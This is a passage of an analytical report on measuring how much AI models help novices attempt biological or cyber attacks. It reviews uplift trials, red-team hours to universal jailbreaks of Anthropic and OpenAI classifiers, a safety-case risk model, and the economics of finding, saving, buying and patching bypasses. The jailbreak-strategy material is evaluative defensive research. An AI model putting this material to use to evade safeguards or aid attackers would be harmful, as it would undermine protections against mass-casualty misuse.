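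Participants had plenty of opportunity to adapt. They could move between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, retry tasks without limit and learn over eight weeks. They could also benefit from waiting, because the organisers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August 2025. But they couldn't use models from other companies, and neither group could ask anyone for help online or study the tasks outside the laboratory sessions, both of which a real attacker could do.

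Even with 153 participants, the main comparison was weak because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

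Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main comparison turned out weak, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

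One criticism of the trial is that paying participants can't reproduce the determination of someone who wants to kill people. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, which may attract conscientious students, but a more determined person might have pushed the models harder or kept practising after a failure. Use of AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong.

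Two findings suggest that stronger motivation would not have changed the result dramatically. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so most of them were not indifferent. People who used AI more were also not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though this comparison is only suggestive because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Both groups received the same pay, so low motivation would distort the estimated uplift only if determination helps people with AI more than people without it. It might, if getting good answers from a model takes persistence. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

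### Why the results don't contradict one another

One trial found a large uplift with safeguarded models, two found none, and one found no significant uplift even with the classifiers off. These results could all be correct, because the trials differ in many ways.

| Trial | Model and safeguards | What people could do after a refusal | What the rules excluded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
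| Mouton and colleagues | One of two safeguarded chatbots from 2023 | Retry for seven weeks, share methods within a team, search the web | Switching chatbots | Plans scored 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without, out of 9 |
| Anthropic | One safeguarded model | Apply an expert's bypass | Choosing another bypass, switching models, learning over weeks | No significant difference from web search; helpful-only group significantly better |
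| Zhang and colleagues | Several safeguarded models | Retry, switch models, stop | Little, but nobody tracked what people did | About 17% accuracy with AI and 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Models from three companies, without classifiers | Retry, switch models, learn over eight weeks, search the web | Asking other people, using other companies' models, studying at home | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |

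Zhang and colleagues' result probably differs from Anthropic's in large part because of what participants asked for. Anthropic's participants were planning to acquire a virus, which is close to what its safeguards exist to prevent. When Anthropic tested its new classifiers on prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack, the classifiers blocked either the prompt or its sample answer in every case. Anthropic's participants depended on one bypass to get any help, and it seems to have worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly had questions that at least some models would answer, and if one model refused, they could try another in the same tool.

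Zhang et al. and Hong et al. both tested novices with models from 2025, but only the laboratory tasks required manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The upper limit of 2.62 in the combined analysis suggests that the relative gain in the laboratory was smaller than the roughly 3.5-fold gain on benchmark questions. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different.

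RAND's result is compatible with the strong performance of Anthropic's helpful-only group because the models were about two years apart and RAND's chatbots had safeguards. A helpful-only group in 2023 might have shown no uplift either.

For the same reasons, the results can't be combined to show that safeguards remove all uplift. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial were already using safeguarded models, so the large uplift it found can't be treated as the uplift without safeguards and compared with Anthropic's trial, where the safeguarded group did no better than web search.

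## Measuring circumvention effort and converting it into uplift

None of these trials gave novices months to work, a free choice of tools and other attackers to learn from, and a trial that did would be slow and expensive. Researchers can instead measure circumvention effort and uplift separately. Skilled testers attack the safeguards, adapting as much as they like, while the organisers record how long the attacks take. A separate trial with a helpful-only arm measures the model's uplift without safeguards. Researchers then combine the two results to estimate the uplift that remains with safeguards in place.

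The testers measure circumvention effort, which is the time or other resources an attacker spends evading safeguards to get a given number of requests answered.

### Hours spent on Anthropic's early classifiers

In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people passed the first question and four of them answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal bypass that drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

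The 50-hour average covers only the four people who finished. The other 335 stopped early, and nobody knows how long they would have needed. Including them would raise the average, perhaps by a lot, so 50 hours is a rough estimate for the most skilled 1% of those who passed the first question and far too low for the rest.

Even after red-teamers found an approach that worked on seven questions, the eighth took at least three hours of active effort. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker has no grader and may build a plan on a wrong answer without noticing, so the same bypass would probably take them longer to use well.

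Other differences could make a deployed system easier to break than these hours suggest. Anthropic planned to deploy smaller classifiers than the ones in the challenge and to block fewer harmless requests. It also expected red-teamers to improve, because few AI systems had such classifiers at the time.

### Answer quality after a bypass

The table gives the average rubric scores from the challenge, for red-teamers' successful answers and for a helpful-only model's answers.

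| Question | Passing mark | Successful answers through a bypass | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Across the eight questions, the successful answers scored 69% of the helpful-only total. Red-teamers moved on once they passed, so their average on six of the questions was within 0.2 points of the passing mark. Those scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set the mark, so the 31% gap doesn't show how much of the model's help an attacker loses by using a bypass. Question 6 is better evidence of lost quality, because red-teamers went well past the mark and still fell far short of the helpful-only model, but it is only one question.

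More recent tests have found bypasses that barely reduce a model's performance. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model), OpenAI describes running its best universal bypass on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the bypass and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the bypass succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The protection therefore came entirely from detecting the bypass. The result may differ for biology tasks.

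### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute try to break the safeguards of leading models and record how long it takes. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found a universal bypass for every system they had tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

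The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new bypass. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

Progress has been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, says that bypassing safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest figures concern hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says the institute found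 universal bypasses for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find similar ones after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported.

These hours aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. While testing GPT-5.6, the institute's experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which real attackers have. The institute's experts are also far more skilled than most entrants to a public challenge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with other companies on a common rating system for bypasses, which might make such results easier to compare.

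Circumvention can take computing power as well as hours of human work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's automated search for bypasses of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or one chip running for 80 years. A lone novice couldn't afford a search on that scale. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no bypass that met its criteria for severity, but that the company's own searches found new ones that helped with developing hacking tools.

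### A model that converts hours into risk

A circumvention time of seven or 50 hours means little unless compared with the time an attacker is willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to make this comparison. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novices who each work alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

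The calculation needs a time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success after a given amount of time, and a willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long people will keep trying. Red-teamers supply an evasion-cost curve, which shows how much time they spent evading safeguards to get a given number of requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only model would give), so the curve can account for less helpful answers.

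| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T$, $f_T(t)$ | Time a person will spend on an attempt, and its probability density |
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts a year |
| $D$ | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ if the developer releases no model |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same with the helpful-only model |
| $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ | The same with the safeguarded model |
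| $r$ | Number of requests answered so far |
| $Q$ | Requests a person makes per unit of time with the helpful-only model |
| $E(r)$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered |

Expected annual damage with the safeguarded model is

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Replacing $p_{\text{post}}$ with $p_{\text{none}}$ gives the damage without the model, $R_{\text{none}}$, and the uplift is $U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. (Clymer and colleagues' own formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, apparently a misprint.) The red team's results enter through one equation:

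$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

A person with the helpful-only model has made $r$ requests by time $r/Q$. A person facing safeguards gets the same $r$ answers and has the same chance of success, but takes $E(r)$ longer. Under these assumptions, safeguards only delay people, so they prevent harm when someone runs out of time or patience.

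The control and helpful-only arms of uplift trials could help estimate $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$, but someone would still have to extrapolate from a proxy task to a real attack. The number of attempts and the time people will spend come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but argue that it is still usually better than no model.

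### A worked example

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a person with the helpful-only model makes two requests per working day, so $Q = 2$. Each day of work adds 0.1 percentage points to their chance of success, compared with 0.02 points for someone without the model. Getting around the safeguards takes half a day per request, so $E(r) = 0.5r$.

By day 60, someone facing the safeguards has spent 30 days on ordinary work and 30 days on evasion, and has had 60 requests answered. Their chance of success is 3%, the same as on day 30 with the helpful-only model, compared with 6% on day 60 with that model. The table gives the chance of success for people who stop after different lengths of time.

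| Days a person will spend | Share of attempts | No model | Safeguarded model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 60 | 40% | 1.2% | 3% | 6% |
| 160 | 10% | 3.2% | 8% | 16% |
| Average | | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |

With 10 attempts a year and 100 units of damage per success, expected annual damage is 10 units without the model, 25 with the safeguarded model and 50 with the helpful-only model. The uplift is 15 units with safeguards and 40 without them.

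### The assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This would be wrong if a short exchange could give someone a usable plan, which Anthropic thinks is less likely but doesn't rule out. A developer could count shorter attempts too, but the safety case also relies on having time to respond to new bypasses. They leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for that.

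They also assume a fixed number of attempts each year, although a helpful model might lead more people to try. If the release raised attempts from 10 to 15 a year in the example, damage with safeguards would be 37.5 units and the uplift would be 27.5 instead of 15. To be conservative, a developer has to use the higher number only for the world with the model, because using it for both worlds would also raise the estimate of damage without the model and give an uplift of only 22.5.

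Another assumption is that attempts are independent. Average damage doesn't depend on this directly, since the formula counts the same damage for ten successes whether they happen separately or together. But attackers who share methods reduce the effort each of them needs to evade safeguards, and tests with red-teamers who work alone won't measure that reduction.

The risk model also assumes that AI affects risk only through time. It leaves out people who stop because they fear arrest, which makes the risk estimate too high and therefore conservative. It also leaves out the possibility that the AI model helps someone cause more damage per attack, which makes the estimate too low unless the developer raises $D$ for the world with the AI model.

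The assumption about request rates is that people want a fixed number of answers per day, $Q$, and gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting $Q$ at an upper bound to be conservative. In their equation, though, a higher $Q$ lowers the estimated risk if $p_{\text{pre}}$ stays the same, because the attacker then needs more answers, and more evasion, to make the same progress. With $Q = 4$ in the example, the person who spends 60 days has a 2% chance of success instead of 3%. A cautious developer should therefore use a low $Q$ in this equation.

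### Same requests, same order

The remaining assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that safeguards only add time spent on evasion. This is the mistake Lucas warned about, assuming that behavior stays the same when the policy changes. A person whose requests keep failing may ask for something else, look up the answer elsewhere, or save their questions until they have a bypass.

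Clymer and colleagues deal with part of this by giving red-teamers more freedom than a real attacker would have. Red-teamers can reword a request, break it into parts, and answer the easiest requests first. This is conservative because a real attacker usually needs answers in a particular order. If the time each request takes doesn't depend on when it is attempted, starting with the easiest gives the lowest possible evasion effort for every value of $r$.

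The list of requests is fixed, and red-teamers may submit only text that the tested model produced, though they may use the web or other AI models to plan their attacks. Suppose a project needs ten answers. Eight take an hour each to get past the safeguards and two take 100 hours each, so $E(10)$, the effort to get all ten, is 208 hours. An attacker who can find the two difficult answers in published papers, at five hours each, needs only 18 hours. Choosing the order of requests doesn't help the red team here, because they still have to get all ten answers from the model.

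A developer could fix this example by letting red-teamers get answers from anywhere. The developer would then need to check that the combined answers were as useful as the originals, separate the tested model's help from help that was available anyway, and allow for attackers who change their plan and no longer need the difficult answers. Each step requires a better guess about how people adapt, and the assumption was meant to avoid such guesses.

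Setting $p_{\text{post}} = p_{\text{pre}}$ gives a bound that doesn't require such guesses. It is conservative whatever attackers do, as long as the people used to estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$ could also use every other available tool. But it gives the safeguards no credit, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". So a developer can make this assumption conservative only by measuring attackers' alternatives or by giving up some or all of the risk reduction the model was supposed to estimate.

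### How adaptation changes the evasion-cost curve

The line $E(r) = 0.5r$ describes someone who starts afresh with every request. A person who looks for a reusable bypass has a different curve:

$$E(r) = F + kr,$$

where $F$ is the time needed to find the bypass and $k$ is the extra time needed to apply it to each request. Someone who receives a working bypass from another person has an $F$ close to zero.

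The next table uses the same invented attackers. It assumes that finding a reusable bypass takes 20 days and that applying it takes no time.

| Days a person will spend | Starts afresh each time | Finds a reusable bypass | Receives a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 60 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 160 | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| Average | 2.5% | 3% | 5% |

People with only 20 days do better by starting afresh each time, and the others do better by looking for a reusable bypass. If everyone chooses the better strategy, the average chance of success is 3.5%, higher than if everyone used the same strategy. The uplift is then 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if everyone starts afresh. A red team that measured only how long single requests take would miss this difference.

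The 0% in the table points to a problem with the equation. It makes someone who spends all 20 days looking for a bypass worse off than someone who never uses the model, whose chance is 0.4%. Some attackers may well waste their time this way, but a sensible one would give up and go back to web search. A cautious calculation would therefore never let $p_{\text{post}}$ fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

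The experts' times are short compared with these budgets, since seven hours is about one working day. If everyone could find a reusable bypass in seven hours, the average chance of success would fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it took 50 hours, the chance would fall to 4.4%. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours shows that safeguards have improved, but it would barely slow down someone with an expert's skill and months available. If these safeguards stop novices, it is because novices lack that skill and can't easily obtain an expert's method.

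The time needed for each further request can matter as much as the time needed to find a bypass. If a person had a bypass from the start but still needed three hours per request, the minimum that red-teamers needed for the last question in Anthropic's challenge, their average chance of success would be 2.9%. That is about the same as for people who search for 20 days and then use their bypass freely. The UK institute's figures cover only the time to a universal bypass, so $k$ can't be determined from them.

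Using the average evasion effort is also risky when attackers differ. Suppose half the attackers receive a bypass on the first day and the other half need 120 days to find one. The average is 60 days, which implies the model gives no help to someone who will spend only 60 days. But half of the attackers willing to spend 60 days would get the model's full help. Developers should calculate the risk for each group and then average the risks.

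Attackers could also buy a bypass. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for one, which it calculates as 50 hours of a skilled red-teamer's time at $520 an hour. That price would use nearly all of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. Anthropic considers such a purchase unlikely, because the seller would have to find buyers who wouldn't report the bypass, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection.

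Waiting for a public bypass takes only time. Anthropic expects highly effective public bypasses to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over 60 days, a patient attacker could still get as many as 6 to 12 days of access. At two requests a day they would get 12 to 24 answers, but someone who had saved up their questions could ask many more. They would have trouble only with follow-up questions that arose after access ended.

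### First discovery among many searchers

How soon a bypass becomes available depends on how many people are looking for one. Suppose that each person finds a reusable bypass at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that one person has found nothing after $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and their average time to discovery is $1/\lambda$. If $n$ people search independently, the chance that all of them have found nothing is

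$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^n = e^{-n\lambda t},$$

so the average time to the first discovery is $1/(n\lambda)$. If one person needs 500 hours on average, 100 people need five. The total effort is still 500 hours on average, but 100 people do it at the same time.

In Anthropic's earlier study, testers found no universal bypass in 3,000 hours. If bypasses turn up at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours of effort, testers would still find none in 3,000 hours about 5% of the time. The study therefore can't confidently rule out an average of 1,000 hours per bypass. At that rate, a thousand people who each tried for an hour would find one on average.

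When people differ in skill, their discovery rates add up. A group of one expert who needs 50 hours on average and 99 novices who each need 5,000 would make its first discovery after about 25 hours on average, because the novices together contribute about as much as the expert.

The formula is too pessimistic if people duplicate each other's work. Many will begin with the same published methods, and if one person fails with a method, the next ten will probably fail with it too. The table shows the average hours to the first discovery if people search in groups of up to ten whose members all try the same things. The last column instead assumes that everyone works independently but first needs 30 hours to learn how the safeguard behaves.

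| People searching | Independent | Groups of ten duplicate each other | 30 hours of learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 77 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 |

Anthropic's challenge is weak evidence that some learning time is unavoidable. If discovery times followed the simple formula with an average of 50 hours, four people would all need 33 hours or more only about 7% of the time. But four people are too few to confirm this, and they had to answer eight questions as well as find a bypass.

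Efforts can also be correlated because everyone faces the same safeguard. Suppose it is equally likely to be weak, so that each person needs 100 hours on average to bypass it, or strong, so that each needs 10,000. With 100 people searching, the first bypass takes one hour on average if the safeguard is weak and 100 hours if it is strong, or about 50 hours overall. If each person instead had a separate even chance of finding it easy or hard, the average would be only about two hours, because some of the 100 would almost certainly find it easy. Cooperation has the opposite effect to duplication, since people who tell each other what failed or divide up the ideas could find a bypass sooner than the same number working alone.

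Anthropic similarly argues that a lone attacker is unlikely to benefit from a private bypass, because the attacker would have to find it well before the bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists also searching. An attacker competing with 99 others who find bypasses at the same rate has a 1% chance of being first.

The weak point in this argument is that there may be many bypasses. If the others find a different one first, the attacker's own bypass may still work after the developer fixes the one they found. Anthropic expects fixes to carry over to some extent, because it has found that training classifiers against one category of bypass can also help against new ones. If fixes don't carry over, a larger crowd gives no protection against the attacker's private bypass and makes a public one more likely to appear.

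## Safeguards that also change: patching, bans and monitoring

The time it takes to find a bypass matters less if the developer patches the safeguard a week later. A trial usually tests one version of a safeguard for a few days, but an attacker whose project lasts months will face several versions and may have accounts banned.

Freezing the safeguard can overstate uplift. Suppose participants in a two-day trial receive a bypass on the first morning and use it to ask 60 questions. A real attacker who asks two questions a day would need a month to ask the same 60, and would get only 20 answers if the developer closed the bypass after ten days. Freezing can also understate uplift, because somebody may publish a better bypass after the trial, or the developer may relax a filter that blocks too many legitimate users.

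### Retraining on earlier attacks

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much it helped to retrain its classifiers on known attacks. It took about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written against an early version and split them in half by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on these. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, or from roughly 880 prompts to 42. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

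The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could probably reduce them by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

This is a static test, even though the test attacks came later than the training attacks. The red-teamers wrote the later attacks against the old classifier and had never seen the new one block anything, so they had no reason to change their approach. Many of the later prompts were probably also refinements of earlier ones, which a classifier trained on variations should catch easily. The result therefore doesn't show how long the new classifier would hold up against people trying to get past it. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give red-teamers the retrained version and let them start again.

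The result is a better guide to attackers who copy existing bypasses than to attackers who adapt. Fast retraining would probably stop most people who find last month's bypass online and paste it in.

Anthropic's block rate of 99.7% on known attacks has the same limitation. The company disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known methods, which gave about 10,000 test cases. It left out disguises so complex that even a helpful-only model couldn't answer the question. About 30 cases got through, but the block rate doesn't show whether these were scattered failures or came mostly from one disguise. If the set consisted of 400 disguises, each applied once to every question, 25 of the 30 could have come from a single disguise that worked every time, which would be a universal bypass.

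A safeguard can block most attacks and still have a universal bypass. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but participants in a bug bounty still found one universal bypass. Repeated retraining doesn't remove the problem either, because it can settle on a filter that is performatively stable, meaning that further retraining doesn't change it. Such a filter keeps missing the attacks it wasn't already catching.

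### One day in five to ten

Anthropic's 2025 estimate that effective public bypasses would be available on at most one day in every five to ten was a judgement, not a calculation. It covers only bypasses that people can easily find with an internet search, and it depends both on how often one appears and on how long it lasts. If bypasses appear every $L$ days on average, each lasts $D$ days, and they don't overlap, the share of days with a working bypass is

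$$\frac{D}{L}.$$

If noticing and fixing a bypass takes ten days, a public bypass works one day in ten when a new one appears every 100 days, and one day in five when a new one appears every 50 days. If it takes 30 days, new ones can appear only every 300 or 150 days to keep to those same fractions.

Anthropic had reasons to expect a low share. Red-teamers had found few universal bypasses, and the classifiers block such a narrow range of topics that most users have no motive to look for one. Biologists with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. The company also expected to hear about and fix new bypasses quickly, and to become harder to attack with each fix.

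In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared the estimate with what had happened. It knew of no public universal bypass since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. But the bypasses that bounty hunters and outside testers reported privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, though it didn't say how much longer, and it was still working on the most recent one. So both $L$ and $D$ seem to have been larger than expected, and the estimate has held up only because public bypasses have been rare.

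People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. A count of days with a public bypass depends on who settles such disputes.

The estimate also leaves out failures unrelated to clever prompts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had written that it would treat a period without working classifiers as similar to, though worse than, a period when a universal bypass was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. The contractors were vetted,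 so the episode doesn't contradict an estimate about the public. But when Anthropic published its favourable review in February, the classifiers had already been off for this group for about nine months.

### Adding the cost of a ban

Bans are awkward to include in a red-team exercise, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for bypasses and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the organisers tell them when they would have been banned and add a penalty to their evasion time. A second team estimates the size of the penalty by trying to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts. Experts estimate how long illegal methods would take, since testers can't try them.

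The previous section's hypothetical attackers spent half a day evading safeguards for each request. Suppose they are also banned after every 20 requests and need five days to get another account. That adds a quarter of a day per request, and their average chance of success falls from 2.5% to 2%. Their chance without the model was 1%, so the bans remove a third of the remaining uplift. If a new account takes only an hour, the bans make almost no difference. Clymer and colleagues assume strict identity checks, but the attackers Google described in 2026 were registering accounts automatically.

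A time penalty also represents every ban as a delay, although some banned users would give up and others would move to another provider.

Patching needs a similar adjustment. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal bypass could get through the whole list of requests before the first update. They assume that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so in the test the developer retrains after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If bypasses are too rare to test patching properly, the developer can write variations of each one found, give them to several testers, and see how long each variation lasts.

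An uplift trial that compresses months of questions into two days has the same problem. Retraining after a set number of answers would correct for it if real attackers spread their questions out instead of saving them up.

### A sudden universal bypass

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal bypass suddenly appears. Simulated attackers start their projects at random times. On a chosen day the safeguards stop working, and from then on everyone has the equivalent of a helpful-only model. Attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. The researchers repeat the simulation many times and track the risk.

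Risk rises gradually after a bypass appears, because each project takes months. With the example settings, it crosses the developer's limit after three months. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model within one month of identifying a problem, so it has about two months to notice the bypass.

In the earlier invented example, attackers' chance of success rose by 0.05 percentage points a day with safeguards and 0.1 without them. For an attacker who works steadily throughout, a bypass that takes no effort to get adds 0.5 points if it lasts ten days and 1.5 if it lasts 30.

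The three-month figure comes from the simulation's settings rather than from data about attackers. The simulation also assumes that the bypass doesn't change how many people try or when they start. That seems doubtful for a well-publicised bypass, because people who had been waiting might all start in the same week, which would push risk over the limit sooner. If the bypass stays private, the developer may not notice it within two months, or at all.

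### Threats that move faster than a patch

Fixing a bypass does not help if the attacker already has what they need. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response is too slow if a bypass lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. It is also too slow if someone gets a plan in one short exchange and carries it out without the model, a case Anthropic considers less likely.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a single exchange could matter more than Anthropic acknowledges. A person may be stuck on only one or two problems, and an answer to those could help as much as months of advice. This seems right for people who already have most of the skills they need. It is less convincing for the complete novices that most trials recruit, who would probably run into a new problem every week.

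If a hacker uses an AI model to write a program that exploits a software flaw, the program keeps working after the model's developer patches the model, until somebody fixes the flaw. For threats like this, a static trial of a day or two may be more realistic than a simulation of monthly patching.

### Keeping, saving and buying bypasses

Attackers can respond to patching by keeping a bypass to themselves, since developers mostly fix the ones they hear about. They can also save it for a better model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, models this choice. Let $h$ be the half-life of a bypass, so that its chance of still working halves every $h$ months, and let $\tau$ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. Each doubling is assumed to add as much value as the bypass has today. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is then

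$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

The first factor falls as the bypass becomes less likely to work, and the second rises as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right).$$

The post sets $\tau$ to 4.3 months, based on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing. The table shows the formula's results for three half-lives.

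| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the bypass still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if a bypass's half-life is longer than about three months, so a developer who finds and fixes bypasses quickly removes the reason to save them. But according to the post, using a bypass makes it easier to discover, so an unused one should last longer than the ones developers see. If the best attackers are waiting, the attacks that developers and trial organisers observe today are weaker than later ones will be.

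This is a toy model, and it fits some attackers much better than others. A well-funded hacking group may well manage a stock of bypasses the way such groups manage software exploits. A lone novice who has found one bypass probably won't calculate how long it is likely to last, and has no guarantee that it will work on the next AI model.

Attackers can also buy a bypass. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found people advertising bypasses for older Claude models and several competitors' models. A week after Fable 5 came out, ZeroFox had found no one offering bypasses for it on Telegram, although one forum user claimed to have got around some of its restrictions. ZeroFox, which sells this kind of monitoring, reported sellers' claims, which aren't reliable evidence that the bypasses work.

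Developers try to outbid the buyers in this market. By February 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal bypass, compared with $26,000 the year before, and more than 100 hackers were taking part each month. The hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and test their attacks on a separate copy of the model using eight biology questions, and Anthropic can train on everything they try. The maximum bounty is now more than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model could pay, although a seller could still earn more by selling the same bypass twice.

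Someone who wants to use a bypass won't report it for a bounty, and participants can report only the bypasses they are able to find. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new bypasses than the company's other sources. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the institute developed a bypass for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A month with no bypasses reported to the bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

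Anthropic also pays firms to search forums and black markets for bypasses and stolen credentials. By February 2026, these firms had found no universal bypass in private channels. Anthropic admits it can't tell whether there were none or whether its contractors failed to get into the right channels.

Together, these measures should work well against a bypass that many people share or that a seller offers widely. They do much less against a bypass known only to one careful person, and a trial with paid volunteers won't represent that person either.

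### Rating how serious a bypass is

How long a bypass lasts also depends on how urgently the developer treats it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an unusually urgent case. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass some of the model's safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

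The announcement came 18 days after the suspension, even though the technique was narrow and had the company's full attention. The 99% figure is another static result, because it covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating bypasses of hacking safeguards, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four things:

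- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

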